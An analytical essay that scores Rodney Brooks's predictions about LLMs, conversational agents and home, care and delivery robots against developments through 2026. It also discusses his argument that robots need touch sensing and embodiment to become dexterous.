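However, checks often do not limit a model's creativity as Brooks expected. In March 2023 he predicted that any reliable application would be so boxed in that its creativity would be "severely limited". That is true of a customer-service chatbot that may discuss only refunds. But a proof checker lets the model try strange ideas, because it rejects incorrect proofs without restricting how the model searches for a correct one.

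Brooks based his expectation for LLMs largely on what had happened with self-driving cars. The Los Angeles Times quoted him comparing the excitement about ChatGPT in 2023 with that about driverless cars when he made his first predictions. Rare situations had delayed the cars for years, and he expected them to delay LLMs too. In his 2024 essay *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a system without general abilities needs training for each of a million unusual events, and that more computing power alone will not solve this.

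The comparison works well for medical advice, where a mistake can hurt someone before anybody notices it, but not for mathematics and much of programming, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. This helps explain why LLMs advanced so quickly in those two fields.

The March 2023 essay ends with nine predictions for the years up to 2030, which Brooks has not scored. Some are too vague to be proved wrong, such as the prediction that people would build surprising things with GPT models, "both good and bad". The best of the nine, that it would become easier to build software that looks a lot like existing software, was correct and if anything understated the change.

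### The conversational agent

Brooks's 2018 table has one row about an ability that LLMs could plausibly provide. It describes a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and "does not easily fall into recognizable and repeated patterns". He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. He thought deployment would be quick because people already had smart speakers such as Google Home and Amazon Echo.

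In January 2024 he wrote that half of this had happened. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns. But its only updatable memory was its "token buffer", the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 he marked the 2025 date as too optimistic. He wrote that an LLM would also need "some form of episodic memory, and probably continuous model updating", and that researchers still had some way to go.

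Chatbots had acquired such a mechanism by then, in a simple form. Six weeks after Brooks's first comment, OpenAI announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was testing a feature that saves facts about a user. If someone mentions a daughter who is allergic to nuts, the system can store a note and add it to the text the model reads in later conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI extended this so that ChatGPT could also draw on the user's past conversations. Google and Anthropic added similar features to Gemini and Claude during 2025, and Amazon began to offer an LLM-based version of Alexa that runs on the Echo speakers Brooks had mentioned.

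These functions do not change the model's weights, so the model doesn't learn from its users as a friend would. The system selects or summarises old text and adds it to the model's input, and it can miss something important or bring up something irrelevant. But the 2018 prediction requires only that the agent carry long-term context, and a chatbot does that if it uses in November what someone told it in March.

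Continuous updating seems to belong to a different row of the same table, where Brooks predicted that an AI system "with an ongoing existence", for which no day repeats another, would not reach the level of a mouse before 2030. If the conversational agent also had to keep learning, it is hard to see why he expected it five years earlier. In his 2026 comment he raises the standard further, since he now wants an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

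An outside judge would therefore probably have marked the 2025 date as right. The first of two reasonable objections concerns the half that Brooks thought was settled. Many readers have learned to recognise chatbot prose by its recurring words and phrases, and in early 2023 the editor of a science fiction magazine could already identify a large number of machine-written submissions. Brooks probably had cruder repetition in mind, like that of older chatbots with stock replies, but he didn't say so.

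The other objection concerns what long-term context means. A reader of the 2018 post pointed out that real conversations involve setting shared goals and keeping track of them, and that many systems seem fine at first but later lose coherence. The chatbots of 2025 only partly met that standard.

A judge who accepts simple memory functions must also reconsider the date for a laboratory demonstration. In July 2021, Facebook released BlenderBot 2.0, a research chatbot that stored notes about a conversation and used them in later sessions. It was much less capable than ChatGPT and could be repetitive, so it probably does not count. If it does, Brooks was slightly too pessimistic about the demonstration.

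Brooks judged himself more strictly here than his own text required. His strict reading of "long term context" lost him credit for a correct prediction. He had also read "driverless" strictly when he refused to count Waymo's taxis, but that reading let his 2032 date stand.

### The 2025 prediction about language models

One of the five predictions that Brooks published in March 2025 is about LLMs. It makes three claims about the decade up to 2036:

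- LLMs "that can explain which data led to what outputs" will be the key to uses that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid.
- Many mechanisms will surround LLMs "to keep them boxed in", and for most applications nobody has invented these yet.
- Companies will compete mainly over those mechanisms.

His first review, in January 2026, was favourable. He pointed to Google's Gemini, which now gives real citations with links, and to coding assistants. He had also seen advertisements on San Francisco buses for a company that promised to control other companies' AI, with slogans such as "Get your AI to behave".

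The citations do not really support the first claim. A link shows a page that the system found while preparing its answer, or one that appears to support the answer. It does not show which of the billions of training documents led to the model's wording, which is still very hard to trace. Coding assistants succeeded without such tracing. The evidence so far is against the claim if Brooks means training data, but if a link to a web page is enough, the claim was already largely true when he made it.

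The second claim is the safest. By 2026 companies were adding search tools, filters, monitors and limits on which files an agent could open. They did this partly because models make things up, as Brooks said, and partly because a capable agent with access to a company's computers can do a lot of damage. He did not mention the second reason in his review, though it becomes more important as models improve.

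The third claim is the most interesting because it could easily be wrong. AI companies have competed mostly over how capable their models are, and have spent enormous sums on training and computing. In August 2026 Brooks noted that nearly all the AI advertisements on buses were now for agents, whose selling point is how much they can do on their own. Neither fact supports his claim. Robust AI's *The Myth Buster*, about a 2025 interview, quotes him comparing researchers and investors to five-year-olds playing football, who all run to the ball. He worried that they would neglect everything except LLMs. If he is right about that, they may neglect the control mechanisms too.

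No one can score the prediction fairly without a clearer definition of "boxed in". If every search tool, proof checker and permission request counts as a box, the prediction is almost certain to come true. Brooks could make it testable by asking each January whether buyers choose an AI product mainly for its controls or for the model inside it.

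## The dates for robots in homes, care and delivery

Four rows of the 2018 table are about robots that do physical work for people, the subject Brooks knows best. By July 2026 he had marked every date before 2030 in these rows as right. He found no convincing demonstration of the first three abilities and very slow progress on the fourth. Brooks described them in 2018 as follows:

- A robot that can find its way around "just about any US home", including the steps, the clutter and the tight gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than (NET) 2026, an expensive product NET 2030 and an affordable one NET 2035.
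- A robot that gives the elderly "physical assistance" with several tasks, such as washing or using the toilet, "rather than just a point solution" (NET 2028).
- A robot that covers the "last 10 yards of delivery", from a vehicle into a house, and leaves the package "inside the front door". The dates are NET 2025 for a demonstration and NET 2028 for deployed systems.
- "Dexterous robot hands generally available", NET 2030 and BY 2040, where he added "I hope!"

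Several machines now do part of what these rows describe, so the marks depend on how strictly a judge reads each description. The strict judge in the table below requires a robot to meet every part of the description with nobody steering it, while the lenient judge accepts anything the wording does not clearly rule out.

| Prediction | Brooks, July 2026 | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
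| Home navigation, demonstration NET 2026 | Right | Right | Too pessimistic if four-legged robots count, otherwise right |
| Home navigation, products NET 2030 and 2035 | Open | Open | Open |
| Help for the elderly, NET 2028 | Right, marked early | Open, probably right | Too pessimistic if powered lifting aids count |
| Parcel delivery, demonstration NET 2025 | Right | Right | Too pessimistic if a 2019 film counts |
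| Parcel delivery, deployed NET 2028 | Right, marked early | Open, probably right | Open |
| Dexterous hands, NET 2030 and BY 2040 | Open | Open | Too pessimistic if the hardware alone counts |

### Getting around a house

iRobot had sold about 35 million Roombas by January 2022, but Brooks noted that they could clean only a single flat floor and sat too low to see most things that matter to people. He thought Amazon's Astro, a wheeled robot with a camera on a mast, was a necessary step forward because it could map an unfamiliar house within minutes. But Astro couldn't climb steps. Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, observed that the robot maid in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons* sensibly moved on wheels. That works well in a bungalow, but a single step stops most wheeled robots, and steps are the first difficulty on Brooks's list.

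In January 2026 Brooks wrote that no robot of the kind people would want at home had shown it could cross a cluttered house and "deal with even a single step". He excluded small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing in a home except scramble about. The 2018 text did not exclude them. Boston Dynamics has sold Spot, a four-legged robot that climbs stairs, since 2020. Spot is not much use for housework, but the prediction is only about getting around, so a lenient judge could count Spot as the demonstration, years earlier than Brooks predicted. The better reading favours him, because Spot normally repeats a route that a person has first guided it along, which is much easier than finding its way through an unfamiliar home.

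Stairs alone are no longer a great obstacle for robots. In 2021, researchers at Oregon State University got a two-legged robot with no cameras to climb real staircases. No robot yet copes with stairs, clutter and an unfamiliar layout at the same time.

Companies have made the most progress on unfamiliar layouts. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence, which trains models to control robots, reported testing a model in three real homes that weren't in its training data. The robots had two arms with simple grippers on a wheeled base, so they couldn't have climbed steps. Without a human operator, they put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each task. They were scored on roughly how much of a task they completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. They did well at all three tasks, though Physical Intelligence called the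 model "far from perfect" and said it didn't always succeed at the first attempt.

The company also varied the number of places in the training data, from 3 to 104. In mock homes, the model trained in 104 places did about as well as one trained in the test homes. More varied data therefore largely solved the problem of unfamiliar homes for simple tidying on one level.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

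In July 2026 Brooks wrote that there had still been no laboratory demonstration. He complained that the "homes" in companies' videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. Two months later Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a test that addresses part of this complaint. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work there without any new training.

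The robot ran on a model called Helix 2.5 and had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

The robot got no credit for doing part of a chore. In the living room, for example, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial also counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports these rules and adds that Figure had trained the robot for the three chores, but in other places and with other objects.

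Figure's robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in one of the company's videos, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A 56% success rate is also far too low for a product. If the robot had that chance at each chore, independently of the others, it would complete all three only about 18% of the time. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reported that Figure itself warned that general humanoid robotics is not a solved problem.

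But Brooks's prediction is about moving around, so the success rate understates how well Figure's robot did, because a robot can cross a cluttered room and still fail to handle a towel. However, none of the three chores required it to climb steps, and 30 rented homes in one region are not "just about any US home". A strict judge would conclude that the full demonstration has yet to happen, though a lenient one would accept that Figure gave it in September 2026. Brooks's date is right either way, because he predicted only that there would be no demonstration before 2026. If the lenient judge is correct, his timing was almost perfect, although he was too quick in July to dismiss the year's progress.

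### Home robots on sale

Brooks also wrote in July that his product dates of 2030 and 2035 were "in real danger" because nobody had shown a working robot in a laboratory. He was treating them as dates by which the products should exist. They are NET ("no earlier than") dates, so a lack of progress only makes them safer, and the danger to them comes from companies that are already taking orders.

The Norwegian-American company 1X offers a humanoid home robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. As of October 2026, it was accepting pre-orders and promised the first American deliveries that year, according to Salvador. 1X said that NEO would arrive with basic autonomy and that owners could book a remote expert for harder tasks. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot.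 Another start-up, Tuesday Labs, was taking deposits on a two-legged home robot at the same projected price, for delivery in 2028 or later. The robot's hardware still needed a major redesign, according to the newsletter summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

Remote operation is a more serious objection here than it was with Waymo's taxis. Waymo's staff advise a car that drives itself, but an operator in a headset moves the robot's body in real time. Someone who accepts Waymo as driverless could still reject a robot that depends on such an operator. However, the 2018 row is about getting around, and NEO might walk by itself and need the operator only for work with its hands, so the objection may not apply. If NEO can get around ordinary American homes, including their steps, before 2030, Brooks will have been too pessimistic about the expensive product.

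### Physical help for the elderly

In January 2026 Brooks acknowledged that a few laboratories had shown robots helping with single tasks, especially in countries with ageing populations. But he saw no general solution in sight, and wrote that humanoids "fail dangerously" in extended contact with people. In July he went further, writing that there was no solid demonstration, meaning "one that works again and again", of even a single task. He marked his 2028 date as correct, 18 months early.

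The best evidence against Brooks comes from Japan. In 2009 the research institute RIKEN showed a robot that lifted a person from a bed in its arms. In early 2025 researchers at Waseda University showed a humanoid that gently rolled a man onto his side, as carers do when they change a patient's nappy. Both were demonstrations of single actions. Care homes can also buy Hug, a machine from the Japanese company Fuji that raises a seated person to their feet. A carer can use it to move someone from a bed to a wheelchair or onto a toilet.

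Brooks's phrase "point solution" describes Hug well. Hug performs one movement that is useful in several places, and a carer has to be there to operate it, whereas Brooks wanted a robot that could do several different jobs. Hug was already on sale when he made the prediction and helps with two of the three activities he gave as examples, but it would be too generous to count it as the robot he described.

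Research on other care robots does little to change this. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies that found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. The review covered emotional support and health monitoring as well as physical help, and many care robots do not lift people.

Brooks will very probably be right about 2028. A robot that supports a frail person has to be strong and to sense and control how hard it pushes. He noted that many companies are making their humanoids lighter so that they do less damage when they fall, but this leaves them too weak to hold someone up. Nobody is likely to solve this, test the result on frail people and start selling it by the end of 2027.

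He does not regard this as a success. He wrote that in 2018 he had been "way too optimistic" that funders of engineering research would recognize the coming shortage of carers and pay for the basic work. He expects most people now aged 40 to 65 to have nobody to look after them at the end of their lives.

But money is only part of the explanation. Japan's government had spent more than $300 million developing care robots by 2018, yet a 2019 survey found that only about a tenth of the country's care institutions had introduced any. Staff have to fetch, set up, clean and supervise the robots, which can take longer than lifting a person by hand. More research on strength and touch would improve the robots, but that alone would not give carers a reason to use them.

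### From the van to the front door

The date for a delivery demonstration arrived in January 2025, but Brooks overlooked it and didn't score it until a year later. He wrote that "nothing at all" had been demonstrated, and he doubted that anyone would deploy such a robot this decade. In July he marked the 2028 date as right.

He also linked to a 2019 film by an American carmaker and a humanoid robot company, in which a robot gets out of a van and carries a package to a front step. The route was easy, with a wide pavement, one electric scooter in the way and three steps. He called the film one of the first examples of "humanoid robot theater", and wrote that even this simple delivery was not much closer to reality seven years later.

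In 2025, however, the Swiss company RIVR and the parcel carrier Veho tested a delivery robot in Austin, Texas. The robot, which has four legs with wheels for feet, carried parcels from a van to the customer's door while company staff watched. The trial was small, but it took place on real streets, so "nothing at all" was too strong.

Neither robot went inside, and the prediction requires the package to end up behind the front door. Amazon had launched a service in late 2017 that let couriers unlock customers' doors, which may explain this wording. The requirement makes the prediction much safer, because a robot would need both permission and the ability to enter the house, and most people are happy to find a parcel on the doorstep. Someone who ignores the requirement could count the 2019 film as a demonstration that came at least five years earlier than Brooks predicted, but they would have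 to trust a promotional film.

The robots that deliver food on pavements are further from what he described. When a reader mentioned one brand in 2018, Brooks replied that it would be very useful to many people but left a problem for anyone who couldn't carry packages up the steps. In July 2026 he added that every such delivery needs at least three people: one to load the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over. This objection is weaker than the one about steps, and a little unfair. A human courier also needs someone to hand over the food and someone to receive it, so the remote operator is the only extra person.

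The deployment date is less secure than the one for elder care. If a company starts a regular service in 2027 with robots that climb a few steps and leave parcels on the doorstep, Brooks would be wrong only if his criteria were applied leniently.

### Hands

Brooks noted in 2018 that the hands on widely used robots had not improved in 40 years, despite impressive laboratory demonstrations. A reader asked him to define a dexterous hand so that people could agree on a test. Brooks answered, "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" and said the reader was being pedantic.

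Without a definition, the prediction could already be wrong. The London company Shadow Robot has been selling a five-fingered "Dexterous Hand" for about 20 years. More recent hands can also sense touch. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have artificial tendons, touch sensors and control over how hard they grip. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. If such hardware is enough, Brooks was already too pessimistic when he published his list.

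He presumably meant hands that can do skilled work, and by that standard his dates are still open. Vargas concluded that NEO's hands were impressive but still needed reliable autonomy before they could do everyday chores. Brooks saw the clearest progress in grippers without fingers. Suction cups have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, partly because the cup changes shape to fit the object. He now thinks specialised grippers for fruit, clothes or small parts may be more useful than copies of the human hand.

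The software that controls robot hands and arms started to improve much faster in late 2026. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control models, tracks five benchmarks. Its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. Performance on tasks that require precision also improved, after a year without measurable progress. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, drove the acceleration, and language models ranked ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

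Most tasks on real robots were still unsolved, the systems were slow, and three months is a short time to judge a trend. But Brooks justified his early rulings on care and delivery by the lack of visible progress in at least eight of the ten years he had allowed, and slow progress in the past is weak evidence about the future when the pace changes this much. The change in pace matters more for his prediction about dexterous hands, which runs until 2030, than for the other two, which have only a year left. If robots with ordinary grippers learn to do most household and factory work before 2030, Brooks will have to decide whether "dexterous" describes the hand or what the robot can do with it.

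In 2025, Brooks predicted that the hands of working robots will still be "pathetic" beyond 2036. If "dexterous" means close to human, he has in effect narrowed his original window for dexterous hands, 2030 to 2040, to its last few years.

### Mice, dogs and six-year-olds

Three other rows compare machines with living things. Brooks did not expect a mouse-level AI system before 2030, or a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He did not expect to live to see a robot with "any real idea about its own existence", or with a six-year-old's understanding of people.

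These predictions are hard to score because Brooks did not say what such a machine would have to do. He wrote beside the mouse row that he would need "a whole new blog post" to explain it. Whether AI agents rank above or below a mouse depends on which abilities count. Agents can write software, which a mouse can't, and now keep notes from one day to the next, but a mouse can find its way home, avoid a cat and raise its young.

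In 2018, a reader named Tony pointed out a different problem with the dog row. A robot only has to *seem* like a dog, so its developers can take short cuts. Tony thought people could have a pet-like social experience with a robot within five years, and asked which part was so hard that it would take thirty. Brooks's answer was mainly about dogs' skill with their paws and mouths, which his prediction does not mention. He expected researchers to put more effort into dexterity than into "dogness". An owner who loves a robot pet might say it already seems faithful, and Brooks could reply that it doesn't seem so to him.

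The prediction about the six-year-old is hard to judge because of the word "real". Language models can explain what someone in a story wrongly believes, which is a standard test of how young children understand other people, and a company could put such a model in a robot now. Brooks would presumably say that the robot had no real idea of people, and he has not described any behaviour that would change his mind.

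### "Humanoid robot theater"

Brooks uses this phrase for performances that make robots look more capable than they are. He wrote that humanoids that dance and somersault do so on hard floors, and have practised each routine for that exact floor. They are not sensing and responding to a new place the way a three- or four-year-old does in an unfamiliar house.

In January 2026 he listed twelve things that people have to accept if they believe the chief executives of humanoid companies. Among them were that the robots had not demonstrated any practical work, could not get up after a fall and could not recharge themselves. Some of this was already out of date. Unitree's G1 could stand up again on its own, and UBTech had shown a humanoid that changes its own batteries. A Figure robot had also done practical work during ten months in a BMW factory in South Carolina in 2025, although BMW needed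 extra safety barriers around it. Salvador reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour.

Sales figures support the charge of theatre better than his list does. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reproduces a Counterpoint Research estimate that companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Most third-quarter growth came from places such as theme parks, shops and public venues. The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but only a few thousand were actually working. Most of the others were for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

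The companies' forecasts are far higher. Brooks cited a chief executive who said his company's robots would be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would be around 13 million robots. Brooks objected that no technology had come close to spreading so fast. That is wrong, because about a third of American adults owned a tablet computer three years after the first iPad. But a tablet cost about $500 and worked on the first day. iRobot needed roughly 20 years to sell 35 million vacuum cleaners, which started at $200, and a $20,000 robot that still needs an operator will not outsell them in four years.

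Forecasts from outside the humanoid companies also differ widely. Scientific American contrasted Brooks's forecast with that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a "few-years-away problem". Six months later Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

Some humanoid makers hold views closer to Brooks's. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, in a story he quoted, that many company leaders thought their industry was overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, said the robots were "not yet well defined products" and compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful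 work.

Another story that month, in *The Information*, described a problem with safety rules. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on the person who pressed it. Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics had solved a similar problem with heavy arms by making the unpowered motors act as brakes. Nobody has yet invented an equivalent for robots that have to balance.

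Agility's accounts for 2026 support Velagapudi's caution. The company sold no robots in the first half of the year and had revenue of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies. It has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and delivery is not due until 2027.

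## Why he thinks robots need bodies and touch to learn

Brooks's doubts about robots rest on a theory he developed in the 1980s. A robot that handles objects among people has to feel and respond to the forces on its body, and he thinks today's training teaches it to do neither. He made the case against the humanoid companies in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, wrote that at least a dozen people soon asked him whether he agreed with it, and that he did not, according to Fernholz's *New York Times* profile of Brooks, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*.

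### Situated and embodied

The best-known early mobile robot was Shakey, which researchers in California built in the late 1960s. Shakey took a picture, turned it into a model of the room, used the model to make a plan and then moved. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that this had worked only because engineers had prepared the rooms. Shakey was extremely slow even in these rooms, which were bare apart from large painted blocks and had dark rubber skirting so the robot could see where the floor ended.

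Researchers who tried the same method on a self-driving vehicle in the 1980s failed because they could not get an accurate three-dimensional model of the road from camera images. Two teams then dropped the model and succeeded with software that found the road in the picture and steered to stay on it.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) had already concluded from such cases that an intelligent system needs a direct connection to the physical world through sensing and acting. An elephant has this connection and is intelligent, though it can't play chess. In the 1991 paper, he said he wanted robots to be *situated* and *embodied*. A situated robot responds to the world as it is at that moment rather than working from an abstract description. An embodied robot has a body, and its actions immediately change what it senses.

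A machine can have either property without the other, as Brooks showed with four examples in January 2026:

| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Not situated** | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning, then lands in a net |
| **Situated** | A robotic face that watches and listens to a person and replies with suitable words and expressions | A warehouse cart that avoids people and moves at a light push, however heavy its load |

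The thrown robot senses only its own rotation, so it would do the same thing in any room. The face reacts to the person in front of it but never pushes against anything. The cart, which Brooks's own company makes, has to control its own motion and react to people at the same time, and Brooks thinks any robot that works among people must do the same.

Critics questioned the theory early on. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a creature can do a startling amount without reasoning, but argued that it can get only so far without concepts. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could study complete agents more cheaply in real software, such as operating systems and databases. Etzioni's suggestion has held up well, since the most capable agents of 2026 are software without bodies. The theory is therefore a poor guide to intelligence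 in general, though it may still be right about physical work.

Brooks wrote, in what he called "the most important sentence" of his January 2026 scorecard, that current training for both walking and dexterity ignores a robot's forces and inertia or tries to cancel them out. He argued that this reduces robots to merely situated machines, "just apps with legs and arms".

That criticism fits the training of robots' hands better than the training of their legs, because a video of someone's hands contains no measurement of force. Engineers usually teach a robot to walk in a simulator that calculates masses, forces and friction at every step, and they vary these numbers so that the robot can cope with the conditions it meets later. Brooks could object that the robot learns to walk in spite of its inertia, whereas people make use of theirs, but the training does account for forces.

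### What human hands feel

Companies building humanoid robots promise a machine that can take over manual jobs without anyone reorganising the work. Brooks reasons that such a machine needs hands about as good as a person's, and that human hands depend heavily on touch.

As evidence, he cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles as she turns a match the right way round. The task takes her four times as long, although she can still see and feel with the rest of her hand.

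Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 receptors for light touch in the hairless skin of one hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four types of receptor differ in how large an area they cover and in whether they keep responding to steady pressure or respond mainly to changes. Meissner corpuscles, for example, detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. More recent work, much of it from David Ginty's laboratory at Harvard, has identified 15 families of neurons involved in touch. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and tension, so a person can feel how heavy an object is and how hard it pushes back.

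A manipulation researcher who commented on the essay as Oliver agreed with Brooks about humanoids but drew a different lesson from the match. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet she found a way to manage without it in only about 20 seconds. Oliver expected that with practice she would do about as well as before. Oliver's group had built soft robot hands that handle objects robustly for long periods without sensors, because the material gives way and adapts to the object.

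Brooks accepts something similar for suction cups. Since the cup adapts its shape, the robot only has to choose where to place it, and he thinks cameras alone might be enough to train such a gripper. He doesn't extend this to a general-purpose hand, which is valuable because it can adapt to anything. But if soft materials can replace some of the sensing in a cup, they can probably do the same in a finger.

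Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that Stenger's dexterity is very different from most people's and falls far short of what factory work or nursing requires. As a counterexample, he described reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. This is better evidence than the match example, because a camera in the robot's head can't see into the pocket. A small camera in the palm might, though, and robots can have sensors that people lack. When a reader suggested infrared, radio and ultrasound, Brooks replied that he did not object to those. He claims that ordinary colour cameras alone will not be enough.

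He also wrote that robots will need better touch sensing than anyone has built, even in a laboratory. His claim about existing sensors was already doubtful with respect to fine detail. In 2024 researchers at Meta described Digit 360, an artificial fingertip with a camera behind a soft surface. It registers contact at about 8 million points and can detect a force of about a thousandth of a newton, roughly the weight of a tenth of a gram. The unsolved problems are covering a whole hand with such sensors, keeping them working through months of hard use, and teaching a robot what the signals mean.

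### What the companies record

Most training data for humanoids contains little or no touch, and Brooks gave two main examples. Figure had just announced that it would teach its robots new skills from first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. According to a press report he quoted, Tesla was giving up the use of motion-capture suits and remote operation to train its Optimus robot, and instead had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding T-shirts or picking things up.

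The other common method is to have a person operate the robot remotely, repeat an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and train a network to imitate the recordings. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, listed the limits of this method in a passage that Brooks quotes:

- The operator doesn't feel the forces at the robot's wrists.
- It is hard to control the separate fingers with more finesse than opening and closing the hand.
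- The robot's hand has nothing close to a human sense of touch, and the operator could not feel it if it had.
- The movements are accurate to perhaps one to three centimetres.

Towels and T-shirts suit these limits, which helps explain why they appear in so many demonstrations. The cloth weighs little, a pinch is enough to hold it, the camera can see whether the grip is good, and being off by a centimetre or two makes no difference.

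Brooks allowed that the companies might be hiding their real methods from competitors. Soon afterwards, in October 2025, one of them, Figure, presented a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips, and its Helix 02 model began using them in January 2026. This supports his view that vision alone is not enough. But videos of people still contain no touch data, so the robot has to collect that data itself.

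Researchers told Fernholz that this is possible with touch sensors, or with what the robot records internally while a person operates it, though it isn't clear that either will be cheap enough. How hard a motor has to work gives a rough measure of force even without a force sensor. When a reader suggested that good motors might be enough for all the sensing, Brooks replied that some of it has to be in the skin that makes contact.

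As an example of better data collection, Brooks described a project by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove-like device with a robot hand fixed to it, parallel to their own hand and about 10 centimetres away. The robot's fingers move with the wearer's, and touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. Brooks first wrote that small actuators reproduced these contacts on the wearer's skin. After a reader's comment prompted him to ask Agrawal, he corrected this to say that the wearer feels only the resistance at the joints. Unlike video, the recordings still pair a person's finger movements with the robot hand's touch readings from the same moment.

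### Sutton's bitter lesson

The companies have a good reason to bet on large amounts of video. Engineers spent decades trying to describe speech and images mathematically, and did much better once they let networks learn from huge numbers of examples. Brooks imagines people in robotics concluding that enough data will also produce dexterity.

The classic statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He argued that over 70 years of AI, general methods that use more and more computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Search and learning later succeeded at Go, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on expert knowledge of the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that building in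 knowledge always helps at first, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use more computing power.

Brooks answered six days later. In *A Better Lesson* he argued that human work had only moved elsewhere, to designing the network and preparing the training data. Image recognition then relied on convolutional networks, which engineers design on the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He also thought too little built-in knowledge causes errors that no person would make. One network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. His other objections were about the resources this approach needed. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computers, he wrote, while a human brain needs 20.

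Six years later, Brooks made this the centre of his case on dexterity. He claims that each great success of learning depended on careful preparation of the data:

- **Speech.** Software samples the sound perhaps 16,000 times a second, strengthens the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and splits each piece into frequency bands. Engineers developed much of this to fit more telephone calls on a wire while keeping speech understandable.
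- **Images.** The camera sends a stream of numbers, which software puts back into a grid so that neighbouring points stay together. The convolutional layers that follow imitate cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the brains of cats and monkeys.
- **Language.** A program breaks text into about 50,000 kinds of words and word parts, and the model turns each into a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3) that places similar words near each other.

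In each case, people already had a technology for recording the signal and reproducing it somewhere else, and engineers had learned from it which parts of the signal mattered. No such technology exists for touch, so we cannot record how a match feels between two fingers and play it back to someone else. Brooks concluded that it is "probably dumb" to try to teach dexterity without that technology.

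Brooks had noticed the need for such preparation by 1991, when he wrote that neural networks "need extensive front and back ends" before they can interact with the world.

Results since 2019 support Sutton more, however. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and has no convolutional layers, could match or beat the best convolutional networks if they first trained it on up to 300 million images. With much less data it did worse. The same year, Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 learned to recognise speech directly from the sound wave, without frequency bands, although many systems still use them. The preparation Brooks describes helped a lot while data was scarce, but it wasn't essential.

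Data for robots is still scarce, so built-in structure should still be valuable. Sutton also said that it helps in the short term. But Brooks doesn't really need the argument about preparation, because he has a simpler one. No amount of computing can recover a force that nobody recorded, unless it leaves a visible trace. Sometimes it does, as when a sponge flattens or a bottle starts to slide. But a plug slightly out of line with its socket looks much the same whether someone presses it gently or hard.

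One reader raised a better objection, that enough video might make up for missing touch, just as text alone had been enough for a machine to master language. Brooks and other sceptics had wrongly expected that to be impossible, which ought to make him cautious. The reader also noted a weakness in the comparison, since the internet already held a vast amount of text, while companies have to collect most data on dexterity themselves.

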